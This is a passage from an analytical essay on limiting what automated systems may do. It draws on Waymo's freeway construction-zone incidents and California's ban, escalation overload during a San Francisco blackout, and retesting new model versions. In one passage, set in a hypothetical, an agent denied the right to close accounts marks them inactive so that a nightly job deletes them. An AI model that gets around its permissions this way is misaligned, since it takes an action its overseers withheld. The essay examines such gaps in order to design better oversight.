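The Washington Times (2026), citing a federal recall report, reports one such incident near Phoenix on 11 April, five more on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the US road safety regulator's record of the defect, gives two possible causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. The incidents are not independent trials, because many cars run the same software and one unusual closure can cause several of them to fail.

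Waymo paused freeway rides and changed its software. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) dates the update from 16 June and lists 3,871 vehicles. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as largely isolated.

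From 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It still operates on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

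Waymo's average crash rate alone would have given a regulator no reason to act. The DMV was right not to wait for a collision, since a car driving at speed among road workers is dangerous even if it misses them. The DMV also restricted only the part of the domain where the problem arose. This is a strong example in favour of permission by task, though people drive into construction zones too, and the sources give no human rate for comparison.

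The DMV set the boundary at freeways rather than at freeway construction zones. The broader boundary makes sense because a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't obey a rule to stay out of it, but its map does show where the freeway begins. The subscription company has a similar choice. The agent can follow "don't decide fraudulent claims" only if it can recognise fraud, but ordinary software can enforce "don't pay more than $50".

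Waymo had dealt with floods in a similar way. In May 2026 it reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA also records that Waymo updated its maps and tightened its own weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix. Its official domain in August still included all rain, so the written permission was wider than the limits Waymo was using, and anyone who read only the permit would have misjudged where the cars could safely go.

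California also lets local emergency officials declare, as events unfold, a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must leave or avoid, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The company must send the order to its fleet within two minutes. An office could similarly let its staff stop the agent from deciding any claim connected with a storm or a payment failure.

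### Permitted steps that add up to something else

An agent can go wrong between decisions even when each one has clear boundaries. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) argues that success at one step of a workflow is weak evidence of success at the next. The steps share a screen, vocabulary and records, so managers easily assume that an agent good at one is good at the others. Holmström builds on a field experiment in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' speed and quality on some tasks but made them less accurate on another that looked similar.

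A good result at one step can also conceal a failure at an earlier one. Suppose the agent first labels each of 1,000 billing messages as routine or as a hardship claim, then answers the routine ones itself. It wrongly labels 10 of the 50 hardship claims as routine. If the company tests the answers by checking that they suit the label, those 10 will look correct. The labels are 99% accurate overall, and the answers may score just as well, but one in five customers who reported hardship gets a standard reply. To find this error, the company has to judge the final outcome against the customer's original message.

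Permitted steps can also combine into a decision that nobody approved. The subscription company might forbid its agent to close accounts but let it mark them as inactive when customers don't reply. If another program deletes inactive accounts every night, the agent can in effect close an account without using the function it was denied. Permissions that cover only the agent's tools wouldn't prevent this. The company would have to check what each change triggers elsewhere and require approval for any that leads to deletion.

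Holmström's remedy is a "delegation contract". This is an internal record, not a legal agreement, and it covers one agent in one workflow. It states:

- the purpose and limits of the task
- which systems the agent may read and which it may change
- what evidence it needs before acting
- when it must stop and hand over the case
- how much it may do alone
- what changes require a fresh approval

In Holmström's billing example, the agent starts by drafting replies for a person to send. It may later send standard messages about invoice status if the payment records match and nothing suggests an exception. At the highest tier it may also close those routine cases, but it may never waive a charge. Each step up needs its own authorisation, based on evidence from that workflow. The manager responsible for the workflow owns the contract, and a senior manager approves the tier.

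The contract resembles the World Economic Forum's profile, but Holmström pays more attention to how authority grows without anyone deciding to extend it. If a clerk can send the agent's draft with one click and the company rewards speed, the agent is soon deciding what customers hear, even though a person formally approves each message. Holmström writes, "Capability is not authority." The argument is persuasive, but it is conceptual, uses an invented example, and sets no error rates. A contract would catch the problem of inactive accounts only if its owner knew about the nightly deletion.

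### Recognising a case outside the domain

An agent can take only permitted actions and still leave its domain, because a case may be stranger than it looks. The company can write fixed triggers for some of these cases. Holmström's list includes a missing payment record, contradictory data, a mention of hardship, signs of fraud, a repeated complaint and low confidence. Ordinary software can check for a missing record, but signs of fraud and low confidence depend on the agent's own judgment, which the company has to test separately.

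A test of whether an agent hands over the right cases needs to report both the share of cases needing a person that the agent hands over and the share of its handovers that were necessary. An agent can score perfectly on the first measure by handing over every case, or on the second by handing over only the most obvious one.

In Doctronic's early results from Utah, physicians judged 69% of the agent's clinical escalations correct. If that rate applies to all its escalations, the agent correctly handed over about 19 of every 100 requests. It recommended renewal for another six that needed a physician if only the first physician had to object, or another two if both did. By this rough estimate, it caught between 75% and 90% of the cases that needed a physician, or fewer if the physicians missed some of the same dangers.

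The other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Most agents in DMAIC-Bench could not reliably identify when to change route, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not consistently better at detecting when they were wrong. A company shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be better at asking for help.

Escalation also fails if nobody is free to answer. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that responses were delayed. Each request was reasonable on its own, but together they left some cars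 stopped and blocking traffic.

An office could have the same trouble. If an agent normally escalates 3% of 1,000 claims a day, two clerks who can each handle 20 will keep up. If a payment failure raises the share to 20%, one day's escalations will take them five days. The company should test whether the clerks can handle the load expected on its worst plausible day. It should also decide what the agent does while a case waits, since a car in an intersection can't wait for a person the way a refund usually can.

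Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so the new behaviour needs its own evidence. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. San Diego's transit agency later cited the blackout when it protested against Waymo's expansion. Huneycutt's letter explains that the utilities commission rejected the protest partly because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road, but that commission staff asked Waymo for more detail about protecting riders during major disruptions.

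### When a new version replaces the old one

A deployment permit in California has no expiry date and lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. Seven kinds of change need approval first: a different level of automation, a new road type, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, a new area, a new vehicle model, different days or hours, and the removal of a listed restriction. New driving software isn't on the list, and the rules require companies to promise updates when they are needed for safety. A company could therefore replace most of the software that makes the driving decisions and keep the same permit.

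If every update needed months of review, cars with known faults would stay on the road longer. But an update may fail to fix a fault, as Waymo's return to the freeway showed, or may introduce a new one.

AI developers release new versions every few weeks, and a version that is better on average can be worse at particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra regressed in how it presented office work, and an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra regressed in its refusals. These cases don't show how common such regressions are in ordinary work, but they do show that a company can't assume its old test results apply to a new version.

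Retesting can be cheaper than the first test, because the company can run both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version gets 15 of 500 refund claims wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong. The new version is better on average, but it has corrected 13 of the old errors and made eight new ones. All eight are among the 40 claims from customers who say they had already cancelled, and none of the corrections are, so the new version gets at least 20% of those claims wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate on that kind of claim, the chance of eight new errors and no corrections would be about 0.4%, the same as the chance of eight heads in a row.

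When every claim ends in a yes or no, the clerks need to check only the 21 claims on which the two versions disagree. They would still miss any claim that both versions get wrong, so the company also needs its original answer key. It also needs enough claims of each kind, which is expensive when there are many kinds. For a rare kind, the company could give the old version's record less weight, perhaps treating 1,000 clean decisions as 100, and have clerks approve the new version's decisions until that version has its own record.

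Holmström would review the agent's permission after a new model, a changed prompt, a new billing policy, a new connection to another system, an incident, or a shift in how often people override the agent. This list is more complete than California's, and rightly includes changes in the work as well as in the model. An agent that learned to apply last year's refund policy may make wrong decisions once the policy changes, even if the agent stays the same. But if every small edit to a prompt triggers a full review, staff will be tempted to stop reporting edits. A short test for small changes and a full one for new models would be easier to sustain.

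In 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency has since issued guidance on these plans for software that uses AI. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what result each must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change may need a new review.

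The subscription company could write a similar plan for its refund agent. A new model might replace the old one if it meets the error limit on every kind of claim, shows no clear decline on any, and still escalates the deliberately impossible cases that clerks wrote. If it fails on cancellation claims, the company could keep the old model for those or send them to a clerk, and let the new one decide claims for late parcels. The plan would not cover a new tool or a new kind of refund, because those change what the agent is allowed to do.

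Such a plan is harder to write for an agent than for most medical software. A device manufacturer usually knows what it has changed, while a company that rents a model may learn only that a new version is available, or that the developer will soon withdraw the old one. The company can't describe the change in advance, so it has to rely almost entirely on the test for protection. It therefore needs clerks who can still decide refunds themselves, in case the developer withdraws the old model before a new one has passed.
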